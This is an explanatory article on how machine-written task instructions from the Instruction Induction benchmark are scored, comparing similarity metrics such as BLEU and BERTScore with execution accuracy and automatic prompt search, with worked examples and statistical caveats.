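# Scoring Machine-Written Task Instructions: Similarity to a Human Reference versus Success When Followed

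## Inducing an instruction from examples, and why it is hard to grade

Instruction induction is the task of working out an instruction from a few examples of it being followed, and writing it in ordinary language. Researchers set this task for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model might see five pairs such as *cat → cats*, and a good answer would be "Convert the input word to its plural form". An instruction that a model writes from the examples alone is called an *induced instruction*.

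Whether a machine-written instruction describes the task depends on its meaning, but researchers mostly judge this with one of two automatic proxies. They measure how closely the instruction resembles one that a person wrote for the same task, or they give it to a model along with new inputs and check the outputs. The same instruction can score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Language models could do tasks from examples before anyone asked them to write the instruction. If a prompt (the text a model receives) contains five nouns with their plurals and then a sixth noun alone, a large model will usually supply the sixth plural. This is *in-context learning*, and the model does the task without stating what it is. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) asked models to state the task. Given *n* demonstrations, each an input *x* with its output *y*, the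 model must write one instruction that gives the matching *y* when followed on each *x*. The prompt describes someone giving a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend writing an output for each. It then lists the five pairs and ends with "The instruction was", which the model completes without training on the task.

### What the sentence is for

One reason to turn examples into an instruction is to shorten the prompt. A model that learns a task from examples in its prompt has to process them again at every query, whereas an instruction is short and reusable. In *Prompt-MII*, Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write instructions for text classification. On average across 90 datasets, the instructions were about 900 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and a Llama model performed about as well with them as with 100 examples that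 took up more than 11,500 tokens.

The other reason is that people can read an instruction. In *iPrompt*, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022) treat the instruction as an explanation of a dataset. From pairs of numbers and their sums, they want text that means "Add the inputs", and they hope to get similar descriptions from scientific data whose pattern nobody knows yet. Honovich and colleagues go further and suggest that a learning system could search for the best natural-language description of its data, instead of fitting a large set of unreadable parameters as ordinary machine learning does. A person could then check what the system had learned.

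That hope conflates two claims, that the sentence is true of the data and that it reports the rule the model itself uses. In one experiment, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) had GPT-4 sort objects by a hidden rule and state the rule it had inferred, then compared the stated rule separately with GPT-4's own sorting and with the true rule. A model's explanation of its behaviour may have no connection to the process behind that behaviour. The two scores for induced instructions grade the sentence against the task, so they bear only on whether it is true of the data.

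### The 24 tasks

Honovich and colleagues built a benchmark of 24 tasks that researchers still use. *GFlowPO* (2026), a method for finding good prompts automatically, reports results on all 24. The tasks range from spelling (give the first or second letter of a word) through plurals, passives, negation, antonyms, rhymes, arithmetic and translation into three languages to harder ones, such as rating how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. Honovich and colleagues chose tasks with simple instructions so that they could study, under controlled conditions, the ability to infer an instruction from examples.

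Each task's data has two parts. The *induce set* supplies the demonstrations from which a model writes its instruction. The *execute set* holds separate inputs for testing a model that follows that instruction. Some tasks also divide the items used to build the examples. For Larger Animal, where the answer is the bigger of two animals, 80% of the animals went into the induce set and the test pairs came from the remaining 20%, so an instruction that merely listed the animals in the demonstrations would not help with the test pairs.

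Each task has 100 induction examples, each consisting of five demonstrations drawn at random from the induce set. A model writes one instruction per example, or 2,400 across the benchmark. Honovich and colleagues tested eight models, which produced 19,200 instructions in total, so grading them all by hand is impractical. Most execute sets also hold 100 items, though a few are much smaller. Common Concept, which asks what several objects share, had only 32 items, and half went to the induce set.

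### Gold instructions and the control group

For each task, the researchers collected ten instructions from English-speaking college graduates, who were shown what a model would see, five pairs inside the same puzzle. The researchers read each instruction and discarded any that did not describe the task correctly. The remaining ones, called *gold instructions*, are the reference for similarity scoring. Each task has several because the same instruction can be worded in many ways.

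The check was necessary because people don't reliably describe their rules either. In the human study that preceded the GPT-4 experiment, participants described their rules much less specifically than they seemed to apply them, and the experimenters did not analyse the descriptions. Gold instructions are also harder to obtain for complex tasks. Xiao and colleagues point out that one sentence could describe each of the original tasks almost perfectly, while their own classification datasets have blurry boundaries and often no correct instruction to compare against.

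A second group of annotators, none of whom had worked on the gold set, wrote *control instructions* from the same kind of prompt. Scoring these the same way as a model's instructions, with any mistakes left in, gives a human baseline for both measures. Similarity scores would be hard to interpret without this baseline, because two people who understand a task will seldom write the same sentence, and even a perfect description is unlikely to get a full score.

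The control group also showed that five examples are enough to identify a task. At least four out of five annotators described the task correctly on every task except Larger Animal, and all of them did on 16 of the 24 tasks. As a separate check, Honovich and colleagues left out the instruction and tested whether models could produce the output for a new input from five examples, 100 times per task. The table compares some of the results. InstructGPT is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions.

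| Task | Example pair | Annotators who described the task correctly | InstructGPT's accuracy from five examples, with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Letter | cat → c | 100% | 98% |
| Second Letter | cat → a | 100% | 34% |
| Pluralization | cat → cats | 100% | 99% |
| Synonyms | alleged → supposed | 80% | 12% |
| Larger Animal | koala, snail → koala | 40% | 82% |
| Sum | 22 10 → 32 | 100% | 100% |

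With so few annotators, one person's answer can change a task's score by 20 points, so the human scores are too coarse to rank the tasks finely. The difference between 80% for translation into French and 100% for translation into German, for example, is surely noise. The scores do support the looser claim that most people can work out most of these tasks from five example pairs.

Larger Animal is the odd case, since only 40% of annotators could state the rule, yet InstructGPT picked the right animal 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Honovich and colleagues don't explain the human result. Perhaps the pairs fit too many rules. A koala is larger than a snail, for example, but it is also furrier and faster, and in this pair it comes first. Second Letter showed the opposite pattern, as every annotator could state the rule but InstructGPT mostly failed to apply it from examples.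 The Synonyms figure understates performance because the test accepts only the one synonym in its answer key.

Doing a task and describing it are separate abilities in newer models too. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a text game with hidden rules. They scored six models on acting efficiently by the rules and, separately, on describing them. People beat the strongest model by 13% at acting and by 30% at describing. The six included small models such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the gap may be narrower for the largest current systems.

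### Examples that fit more than one rule

Honovich and colleagues show that a single demonstration can fit two rules. Their example, "The coffee is too hot" → "The, too, hot", fits both "write all the words that contain the letter T" and "write all the words with three letters". A second demonstration using "My dog ate it" would distinguish the rules, because the letter rule gives "ate, it" and the length rule gives "dog, ate". Using "The cat sat" instead would not help, since every word in it has three letters and a T.

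This is usually called *task ambiguity*, which *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) defines as examples that do not uniquely identify the task the user intended. More examples help only if they distinguish between the possible tasks. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) builds test cases in which nearly all the demonstrations fit two rules and only one shows which rule is correct. In one case, the output repeats the input's symbol, and the rule is either "add two more" or "double the number". Both rules turn two symbols into four, so no number of two-symbol examples can distinguish them. A single three-symbol example would, because adding two gives five symbols and doubling gives six.

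Zheng and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by controlling which demonstrations the player sees. In their game, a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. A player who sees only that a ranger-prophet needs a large red weapon and a captain-chirurgeon a short purple one can't tell whether "ranger" determines the size, the colour or neither. Their *identifiability condition* therefore requires demonstrations in which one attribute changes while the other stays the same, and every attribute value must appear at least once.

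The 24-task benchmark has no such guarantee. Honovich and colleagues constrained some draws, so that a set of movie reviews, for instance, always contains at least two positive and two negative ones. Otherwise they rely on chance, and argue from the human study that five demonstrations typically resolve the ambiguity. The study does show that people settle on the intended rule, but people have expectations about what tasks someone would set. The examples alone can be more ambiguous. If four in five nouns form their plural with a plain *-s*, for example, about a third of random five-noun draws will contain only such nouns, and "Add an s" will fit every pair as well as "Write the plural" does.

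This makes grading difficult. "Add an s" meets the formal requirement of the task, since following it gives the right output for each of the five inputs, but it is the wrong rule for pluralization because the plural of *baby* is *babies*. A grader therefore has to judge the instruction against the intended task, which the model never saw, and a low mark may reflect an unlucky sample of examples as much as a weak model.

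### Correct instructions and effective prompts

A *correct instruction* is one whose ordinary meaning identifies the intended task. Honovich and colleagues similarly describe it as one that can guide humans to the expected output. Whether an instruction is correct does not depend on what any particular model does with it.

An *effective prompt* is a text that makes the model following it, the *executor*, produce the right outputs, whatever the text means. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) take this view in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. They treat the instruction as a program and the executor as the computer that runs it, and they search for the text with the highest expected score on the task's input-output pairs, without scoring its meaning. They argue that models may process instructions in ways that are not intuitive to people, so the only way to measure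 an instruction's quality is to run it.

That position is sensible for somebody who wants a reusable prompt, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to read the sentence and learn something about the data. The two aims would coincide if models responded only to what a prompt means, and there is good evidence that they have not always done so. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompt templates for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models learned just as fast with many irrelevant or misleading templates as with good ones. The pattern held for models with up to 175 billion parameters and for models trained to follow instructions. Those systems are old, and the effect may well be weaker in current ones.

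Unlike correctness, an instruction's effectiveness also depends on the executor. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) notes that optimized instructions are often specific to one model. In Xiao and colleagues' system, instructions from a generator trained with a Llama executor helped a Qwen model, but less than instructions from a generator trained with a Qwen executor.

A score can be a *false pass*, which is a high score for an instruction that does not describe the task, or a *false failure*, which is a low score for one that does. Both errors can occur whether the score measures similarity to a human reference or success when a model follows the instruction. With similarity scoring, "Extract the second letter of the input word" can score high even though it describes the wrong task, because it differs by one word from the correct instruction for First Letter. A sound paraphrase can score low because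 it shares hardly any words with the reference. When a model follows the instruction, a misleading one can happen to trigger the right behaviour, and a clear one can score low because the model is too weak for the task.

Both terms assume that someone can say whether an instruction describes the task, but some instructions fall in between. *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning* (2023) gives rules for grading by hand that allow for this. The top grade goes to an instruction that a person could carry out without examples and that also works on data of a different kind. An instruction that a person could carry out but that does not generalize gets the middle grade, and one that even a person could not use gets the bottom grade. Its bad cases from movie reviews include "Watch the movie and write a review", which mistakes the task, and "Provide an output for each of the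 given inputs", which fits any task. "Add an s" would probably earn the middle grade because anyone can follow it, but it fails on irregular nouns.

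## Scoring by similarity to a human-written instruction

A *reference-based score* measures how similar an induced instruction is to one or more human-written (gold) instructions. Researchers borrowed these scores mainly from machine translation, where BLEU is the most widely used measure, and summarization, where ROUGE is common. Both count shared words, while newer measures use a language model to compare meanings.

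The gold instruction for a task might be "write the plural form of the input word". Candidate A, "write the singular form of the input word", changes one word and describes the wrong task. Candidate B, "make each noun mean more than one", is clumsy, but a person could follow it and get the right answers, so a good score should rank B above A.

### Counting shared words

BLEU counts *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length, it calculates the candidate's *precision*, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. In *BERTScore* (2019), Zhang, Kishore and colleagues explain that BLEU lets each n-gram in the reference match only once, a rule known as *clipping*. Without clipping, the candidate "the the the the" would get full marks for single words, but the rule limits it to two matches out of four because the gold instruction contains "the"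 twice.

BLEU typically combines the precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words through their geometric mean, which means multiplying the four numbers and taking the fourth root. For candidate A, 7 of the 8 single words match, along with 5 of the 7 pairs, 3 of the 6 triples and 2 of the 5 four-word runs:

BLEU(A) = (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5)^(1/4) = (1/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.59

Candidate B is correct but shares no words with the gold instruction, so all four precisions are 0. Its BLEU score is therefore also 0, far below that of the wrong instruction.

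A *brevity penalty* then lowers the score of candidates that are too short. Precision alone can't do this, since the fragment "of the input word" matches the gold instruction perfectly at all four lengths but doesn't describe the task. Candidate A has the same number of words as the gold instruction, so it isn't penalized.

BLEU penalizes short texts heavily because it multiplies the precisions. "Pluralize the input word" is a perfect instruction, but its only four-word run doesn't occur in the gold instruction, so its four-word precision is 0 and the whole product is 0. This matters less in translation, because standard BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so one sentence without a four-word match has little effect on the score. SentBLEU is a smoothed version for single sentences, but Zhang and colleagues still found it less reliable than their own measure for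 judging individual examples.

ROUGE-1 compares single words and measures *recall*, the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate. Word-level F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. In the candidate "Pluralize the input word", three of the four words match the gold instruction, so precision is 0.75. The gold instruction has eight words, so recall is 3/8, or 0.375, and F1 is 0.5.

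The table gives all three scores for these candidates, calculated without smoothing and ignoring capitals and punctuation. The last row uses another of the 24 tasks, Difference, whose gold instruction is "subtract the second number from the first".

| Candidate | Describes the task? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: write the singular form of the input word | No | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
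| B: make each noun mean more than one | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pluralize the input word | Yes | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Subtract the first number from the second | No | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Difference candidate contains the same words as its gold instruction, so every measure based on single words gives it a perfect score, even though it subtracts in the wrong order. BLEU also compares longer runs of words, which do capture the difference in word order here. They don't help with candidate A, where only one word is wrong but that word changes the task.

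Word-level F1 is crude but still in use. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) uses it to grade a chatbot's answers. A small model infers the instruction that most plausibly produced an answer, and the answer's grade is the F1 between that inferred instruction and the user's actual instruction. Across 13 small models, this method picked the best of four answers 34.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

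Most of that gain came from questions where the bad answers were off topic, on which the method reached 59.6%. It reached only about 28% where the answers differed in their facts or mathematics. That weakness isn't all due to F1, since a wrong answer to a sum still points to the same question as the right one. But the results fit the arithmetic, which suggests that word overlap is decent evidence that two instructions concern the same subject and poor evidence that they ask for the same thing.

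### Comparing words by meaning

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. Zhang and colleagues motivate it with an example whose reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

The calculation starts with an *encoder*, a language model that turns each token of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Tokens with similar uses get similar vectors. A token's vector also depends on context, so "plural" gets a slightly different one in each sentence. The similarity of two tokens is the *cosine* of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

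BERTScore then matches every token to its most similar counterpart in the other sentence. Zhang and colleagues call this *greedy* matching, since each token takes its best match even if another token has already taken it. For a gold instruction *g* and a candidate *c*:

- Recall *R* is the average, over all tokens in *g*, of each token's highest cosine with any token in *c*.
- Precision *P* is the average, over all tokens in *c*, of each token's highest cosine with any token in *g*.
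- *F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), as in word-level F1.

Candidate B can now earn some credit, because "plural" can partly match "more" or "noun". The amount depends on the encoder and can't be worked out by hand. For candidate A, if the seven shared words match perfectly and the cosine between "plural" and "singular" is, for illustration, 0.8, recall is (7 + 0.8)/8 = 0.975. Even if that cosine were 0, recall would be 0.875. Averaging over tokens dilutes the effect of a single wrong word, however wrong it is, so BERTScore probably still ranks A above B.

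The evidence that BERTScore improves on BLEU is good, but it comes from text other than instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared both measures with human ratings of machine translations. For individual sentences translated from German into English, the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.55 for BERTScore and 0.42 for BLEU. They also tested whether the measures score real paraphrases higher than sentence pairs in which swapped words change the meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BLEU scored 0.53 and BERTScore 0.69. They describe BERTScore's result as robust, which it is compared with BLEU's, but it is still closer to guessing than to perfect.

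There is less evidence on how well similarity measures work for instructions themselves. In preliminary studies, Honovich and colleagues found that BERTScore predicted instruction quality better than BLEU and ROUGE, but they give no figures and say that all the measures showed similar trends.

### What a score of zero means

Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret because they cluster near the top of the scale. Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other sentence, so even unrelated sentences score well above 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer *baseline rescaling*. They made a million pairs of random sentences from the web, took the pairs' average score *b*, and converted each raw score *S* to (*S* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). A pair as similar as the average random pair then scores 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. The conversion doesn't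 change the ranking of the candidates.

In the documentation for *bert-score 0.3.13*, the same example files have an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it. Solving the formula for *b* gives about 0.83, which is roughly what two unrelated sentences score with that encoder. A raw score of 0.85 is therefore almost no evidence of similarity. The made-up 0.975 for candidate A would become about 0.85 after rescaling.

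Rescaling can also make scores negative, since any raw score below *b* ends up below 0. Honovich and colleagues publish averages multiplied by 100, and the lowest is −7.7, for the smallest GPT-3 model. They name the software version and the encoder but don't mention rescaling, which is off by default in both the original package and the copy distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They almost certainly switched it on, because without it a negative average would mean that the typical token had nothing even slightly similar to it in any gold instruction, which is hard to imagine for two English sentences.

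A rescaled score of 60 means that an instruction's similarity to the reference is 60% of the way from that of random sentences to a perfect match. It does not mean that the instruction is 60% right or that 60% of the instructions are right. The control instructions, which were mostly correct, averaged 60.0 on this scale, so 60 is a more sensible target for a model than 100.

### Several gold instructions, one encoder and too many function words

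Honovich and colleagues compare each induced instruction with every gold instruction for its task and keep only the highest F1. Averaging would penalize even an exact copy of one gold instruction for differing from the other nine. With the maximum, candidate B can still score well if one of the gold instructions is something like "turn one into more than one".

However, taking the maximum can only raise scores, and it raises them for wrong instructions too, because each extra gold instruction is another that a wrong candidate might closely resemble. Equally good induced instructions will also tend to score slightly lower on tasks that confused the annotators, because those tasks have fewer correct references left.

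Different encoders also give the same pair of sentences different scores. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve encoders and recommended RoBERTa-large for English. The release notes for the package, *bert score*, later suggested DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI for closer agreement with human scores, and Honovich and colleagues used that model. MNLI is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A model trained on it might separate "plural" from "singular" better than most, but the release notes recommend the model for its results on translations and don't mention instructions.

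Mehri and Shwartz (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Generative Models with Instruction Tuning*, warn that measures designed for one task don't necessarily transfer to another, and BERTScore's results support this. Zhang and colleagues recommend its F1 score because it was more reliable on translations than precision or recall. But on image captions from twelve systems, F1 had a correlation of only 0.32 with how often people rated a system's captions at least as good as human ones. The correlation was 0.89 for recall and slightly negative for precision.

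Instructions seem to me more like captions than translations, because people describing the same thing mention different details. An induced instruction that adds a harmless remark, such as "the input is always a single word", loses precision but not recall. Recall also has a weakness, because a long, rambling instruction can include every word of the gold one.

Recall also counts function words as much as the words that identify the task. In "write the plural form of the input word", only "plural" distinguishes the task from dozens of others, but it counts for one-eighth of the recall, the same as each "the". BERTScore can optionally use *inverse document frequency* weighting, which gives more weight to rare words. If a word occurs in *m* of the *M* reference sentences, its weight is −log(*m*/*M*).

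Honovich and colleagues publish a one-line instruction for each task, 22 in all because the three translation tasks share one. The word "the" occurs in 21 of these instructions and "plural" in one, so their weights are about 0.05 and 3.09. Weighting all eight words of the gold instruction this way raises the share of "plural" from 12.5% to about 32%. Candidate A's mistake would then lower its score two to three times as much.

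Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting clearly helped with captions, raising the correlation for recall from 0.89 to 0.92, but made little difference to translations, so they left it out of most of their experiments. The weighting looks like an easy improvement for instructions, which are full of stock phrases such as "the input word", but it is off by default in the Hugging Face version, and Honovich and colleagues don't mention using it.

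### Asking a model whether two descriptions mean the same

A language model can also compare the gold description and the candidate directly and judge whether they mean the same thing. Researchers call this use of models *LLM-as-a-judge*. A competent judge should have no trouble with the examples in the table above, since telling "plural" from "singular" takes only ordinary reading.

DiscoveryBench, a benchmark for finding patterns in data, uses a structured version of this approach. A system receives one or more data tables and states a hypothesis to answer a question about them. In *Agentics 2.0* (2026), Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse describe how the benchmark grades this answer against a known gold hypothesis. Both hypotheses take the form "under context *c*, variables *v* have relationship *r*". The judge, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, splits any multi-part hypothesis into sub-hypotheses, then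 scores how well the contexts align, how well the variables align and whether the relationship is accurate. The benchmark combines these scores into one number from 0 to 100.

Induced instructions could be split into the same parts. For pluralization, the context is that the input is a noun, the variables are the input word and the output word, and the relationship is that the output is the plural of the input. Candidate A gets the context and variables right but the relationship wrong, so the grader can see what kind of mistake it made. A's total score depends on how the part scores are combined. Averaging them would give A two-thirds of the marks, while multiplying them would give it none. Multiplying seems right to me for instructions, because an instruction with the wrong relationship describes a different task.

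The results on DiscoveryBench suggest that this sort of grading is at least not generous, since the best score that Gliozzo and colleagues cite from earlier work is 33.7 out of 100. A low score could also come from a judge that fails to recognize correct hypotheses in unfamiliar wording. The total doesn't show whether this happened, so somebody has to read a sample of the judge's decisions to find out.

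The judge's ability matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues asked their 13 small models to judge chatbot answers directly, the models picked the best of four only 17% to 21% of the time, depending on how the question was asked, which is worse than guessing. I wouldn't read this as a case against the method, because judging whole answers is harder than judging whether two short sentences agree, and the largest current models are far better judges than these. But a model judge's score is hard to interpret unless the report names the judge and the prompt. BERTScore has a milder form of the same problem, and its software prints a short code with each result that records the encoder, the layer and whether rare words got extra weight.

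### The case for reference-based scores

The most practical argument for similarity scoring is speed. Zhang and colleagues processed 192.5 pairs of sentences per second with BERTScore on a single graphics card of the time. At that rate, comparing all 19,200 instructions from the 24-task benchmark with ten gold instructions each would take about 17 minutes, or somewhat longer with a bigger encoder. Having a model follow every instruction on every test input would take more than a million and a half runs. BLEU takes about a third of BERTScore's processing time.

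These scores also need no executor. If a model can't do a task, we learn little about an instruction by having the model follow it. InstructGPT mostly failed at Second Letter, for example, but "Extract the second letter of the input word" is still a correct instruction, and a reference-based score gives it full credit. These scores are also easier to reproduce, because anyone can download an encoder and keep it, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service.

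I think the best argument for these scores is that they are based on the text itself. Comparing an induced instruction with a correct one is a direct, if clumsy, way to check what it means. Gibberish that happens to make a model produce plurals has little in common with "write the plural form of the input word", so it will score low even on BLEU.

This method needs a correct instruction to compare with, so it works only for problems that somebody has already solved. This is fine for benchmarks, which test systems on known answers. But no reference instruction exists for scientific data whose pattern nobody knows, where an induced instruction would be most valuable. Honovich and colleagues also expect instructions for more complex tasks to be harder to evaluate, particularly with reference-based methods, since a page of annotation guidelines can be correctly worded in far more ways than "write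 the plural".

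## Scoring by following the instruction

BLEU gives "make each noun mean more than one" a score of 0, although anyone who followed it would write the right plurals. *Execution accuracy*, which Honovich and colleagues introduced for induced instructions, instead grades an instruction by the results of following it. The executor receives only the instruction and a new input, and the score depends on how often it produces the right output.

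Researchers already graded machine-written code this way, by running it and checking the result. An instruction in plain English needs a reader to follow it, and a language model serves as that reader.

### From one instruction to a score

For an instruction *I*, a task *T* and an executor *M*, execution accuracy is:

Accuracy(*I*) = (1/*N*) × Σ Score_T(*M*(*I*, *x*ₙ), *y*ₙ), summed over *n* = 1 to *N*

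Here *x*ₙ is an input from the task's execute set, *y*ₙ is the correct output and *M*(*I*, *x*ₙ) is the executor's output. Score_T is the task's own metric, which scores each output from 0 to 1. *N* is 100 for most of the 24 tasks.

Suppose the instruction is "Write the plural form of the given word" and the input is "cat". The prompt template that Zhou and colleagues used for this benchmark has labelled lines for the instruction, the input and the output, and the output line is left empty for the executor to fill in. The grading procedure lowercases the first sentence of the executor's reply and compares it with the answer key, so "Cats" scores 1. If the next input is "baby", the reply "babys" scores 0. An instruction that leads to 93 right answers out of 100 has an execution accuracy of 0.93.

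Honovich and colleagues did this for each of the 100 instructions that a model wrote for a task, which takes 10,000 runs per task. They averaged the results within each task and then across all 24 tasks. InstructGPT's instructions averaged 43.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Ideally, people would follow the instruction, and the executor is a cheap substitute for them. Honovich and colleagues used the largest InstructGPT model as the executor, including for instructions it had written. They acknowledge that this might favour the model's own instructions, but no other model followed instructions as well in their early experiments. Researchers now have many capable models to choose from, so they can easily use different ones to write and follow the instructions.

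### How precise the score is

The test inputs are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *N* inputs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For an accuracy of 0.44 and 100 inputs:

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) ≈ 0.05

The true accuracy could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.54. If another instruction for the same task scores 0.50, that is weak evidence that it is better. Testing both instructions on the same inputs helps, since an unusually hard set of words then lowers both scores. The uncertainty is larger for Common Concept, which has only 16 test inputs, so its standard error could be as high as 0.12.

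Testing more instructions doesn't remove this error if they all use the same inputs. If the 100 nouns in the pluralization set happen to be easy, every instruction for that task scores higher. The average over the whole benchmark is more stable, with a standard error from this source of only about 0.01, because each task has its own inputs.

Hosted models also add some randomness, because the same prompt can produce different replies. *One Prompt is not Enough* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests treating a gap of less than one percentage point between two methods as a tie. That margin allows for randomness in the replies, but it is much too small to cover the sampling error on a single task with 100 inputs.

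### Matching the answers instead of the instruction

Honovich and colleagues grade the executor's outputs by comparing them with reference answers. The table shows how they score the outputs on each of the 24 tasks.

| Metric | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13 tasks, including Pluralization, Antonyms, Sum and Sentiment Analysis | "cats" for *cat* |
| Same set of words, in any order | Starting With, Membership | "cat, frog, lion, whale" matches "frog, cat, lion, whale" |
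| Output is one of several accepted answers | Rhymes, three translation tasks, Sentence Similarity, Word in Context | "same", "yes" and "true" all count as the same answer |
| Output contains the accepted answer | Synonyms | A list of words counts for *alleged* if it includes "supposed" |
| Word-level F1 against a reference answer | Formality, Common Concept | Partial credit for shared words |

The count of 13 includes Cause Selection. The dataset description mentions no special metric for this task, but Honovich and colleagues elsewhere call its metric lenient, without explaining how.

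Execution accuracy thus compares outputs, rather than instructions, with a reference. This is usually better. An instruction to form plurals can be worded in many ways, but *cat* has only one plural, so exact match is a fair test of the output but not of the instruction.

The trade-off is worse when an input has several good answers. The answer key for Antonyms lists one word per input, so an executor that gives a different but valid opposite scores 0. Formality is scored by counting shared words, which caused problems in the previous section. One of its inputs is "Please call once you get there", with the reference answer "Please call upon your arrival". "Kindly telephone when you arrive" is a reasonable formal version, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference, whereas copying the input unchanged would score 0.36.

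The format of an answer can also matter as much as its content. In one test in *Strategy-Induct*, models had to decode words whose letters had all been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 98.4% right with a short description of the task, but 24.6% with a prompt that asked it to work out a strategy first. *Strategy-Induct* attributes such drops to answers in the wrong format, so the lower score doesn't show that planning made the model worse at decoding.

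### Comparing the score with people's instructions

InstructGPT's average of 43.6 is hard to judge on its own, so Honovich and colleagues had the same executor follow instructions written by people. These control instructions averaged 66.4. InstructGPT reached 65.7% of this human baseline (43.6/66.4), while the original GPT-3, with an average of 6.5, reached 9.8%.

The gold instructions are known to be correct, so any marks they lose are probably due to the executor or the answer metric. Their score is therefore roughly the highest a correct instruction can get. If the gold instructions for a task scored 0.30, an induced instruction that scored 0.28 would have done about as well as anyone could expect.

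The human control instructions had an average execution accuracy of 66, although Honovich and colleagues read them and judged about 92% correct, averaged over the tasks. Even if every incorrect instruction scored 0, that would explain only about 8 of the 34 points between the control group's score and a perfect one. The other 26 or so must come from the executor and the metrics.

The gold instructions' score is only an approximate ceiling. On some tasks the control instructions scored higher, which Honovich and colleagues attribute to variance in the executor. Two correct instructions can also differ in how well they suit a particular model.

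### Searching for the highest score

Execution accuracy needs no human judgement once the input-output pairs exist, so a program can search for the instruction that maximizes it. Zhou and colleagues built such a program, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). In the notation used above, it looks for:

*I*\* = the instruction *I* with the highest expected value of Score_T(*M*(*I*, *x*), *y*)

The expectation is over the task's possible input-output pairs. Nobody can try every possible text, so APE approximates the search in four steps:

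1. A model reads five input-output pairs and writes a pool of different instructions, 50 by default.
2. The executor follows each instruction on a small random sample of the training pairs.
3. APE drops the low scorers and tests the rest on fresh samples, so that most of the computation goes to promising candidates.
4. It scores the few survivors on all the training pairs and returns the best one.

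In an optional step, a model paraphrases the best instructions, and the paraphrases go back into the pool. Zhou and colleagues found that this added little, and they left it off by default.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 50 instructions all have a true accuracy of 0.44, and each is scored on a different set of 100 inputs. The highest score would be about 0.55 by chance. Scoring every instruction on the same inputs would reduce this effect but not remove it. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the winner's accuracy on separate test inputs.

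The summary figure is an *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. With InstructGPT as both writer and executor, APE reached 0.810 across the 24 tasks, compared with 0.749 for human instructions. These human instructions are the gold set, so the 0.749 isn't comparable with the control group's plain average of 66.4. The comparison also favours APE because it tried its candidates on the executor before choosing one, while nobody had selected the gold instructions for how well InstructGPT followed them. A fairer test of writing ability would let people try out several wordings too.

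Many of APE's best instructions are ordinary, correct descriptions, such as "pluralize the word", which scored 1.00. For the Second Letter task, it found "input a word and output the second letter of the word", which scored 0.87. InstructGPT had scored only 34% on that task from five examples. It could usually find the letter when told to, so its main difficulty was apparently working out the task. But APE scores only the outputs, so if a lenient metric or a quirk of the executor gives strange text the highest score, the search will choose that text over a correct description.

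Zhou and colleagues also tried a finer-grained score, the logarithm of the probability that the executor assigns to the correct answer, log *P*(*y* | *I*, *x*). Suppose two instructions both fail to produce "cats", but the executor assigns that answer a probability of 0.3 under one and 0.001 under the other. Execution accuracy is 0 for both, while the log probabilities are about −1.2 and −6.9. Zhou and colleagues hoped this extra information would help the search when most candidates were bad.

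For each task, they generated 250 instructions and checked how well each score predicted accuracy on test inputs. Execution accuracy was the better predictor. This is a fair reason to prefer it for finding prompts that work, but it isn't evidence that execution accuracy is better at identifying correct descriptions, because the test accuracy being predicted was itself an execution accuracy.

### Comparing methods by answer accuracy

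*Strategy-Induct* is a recent example of the same practice. Its method gives a model three questions without their answers, usually with a short phrase that names the task. The model writes a strategy for solving each question, then combines the strategies into one instruction for the whole task. The paper compares this method with others by how accurately models answer when they follow the resulting prompts.

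The main competing method, Induct, writes its instruction directly from the questions. The paper compares the two methods in 60 settings (three datasets with 20 model configurations each) and reports 44 wins, 3 ties and 13 losses for the new method. This count treats any difference, however small, as a win or a loss. If gaps of less than one percentage point count as ties, the published accuracies give 34 wins, 19 ties and 7 losses, which still puts the new method clearly ahead.

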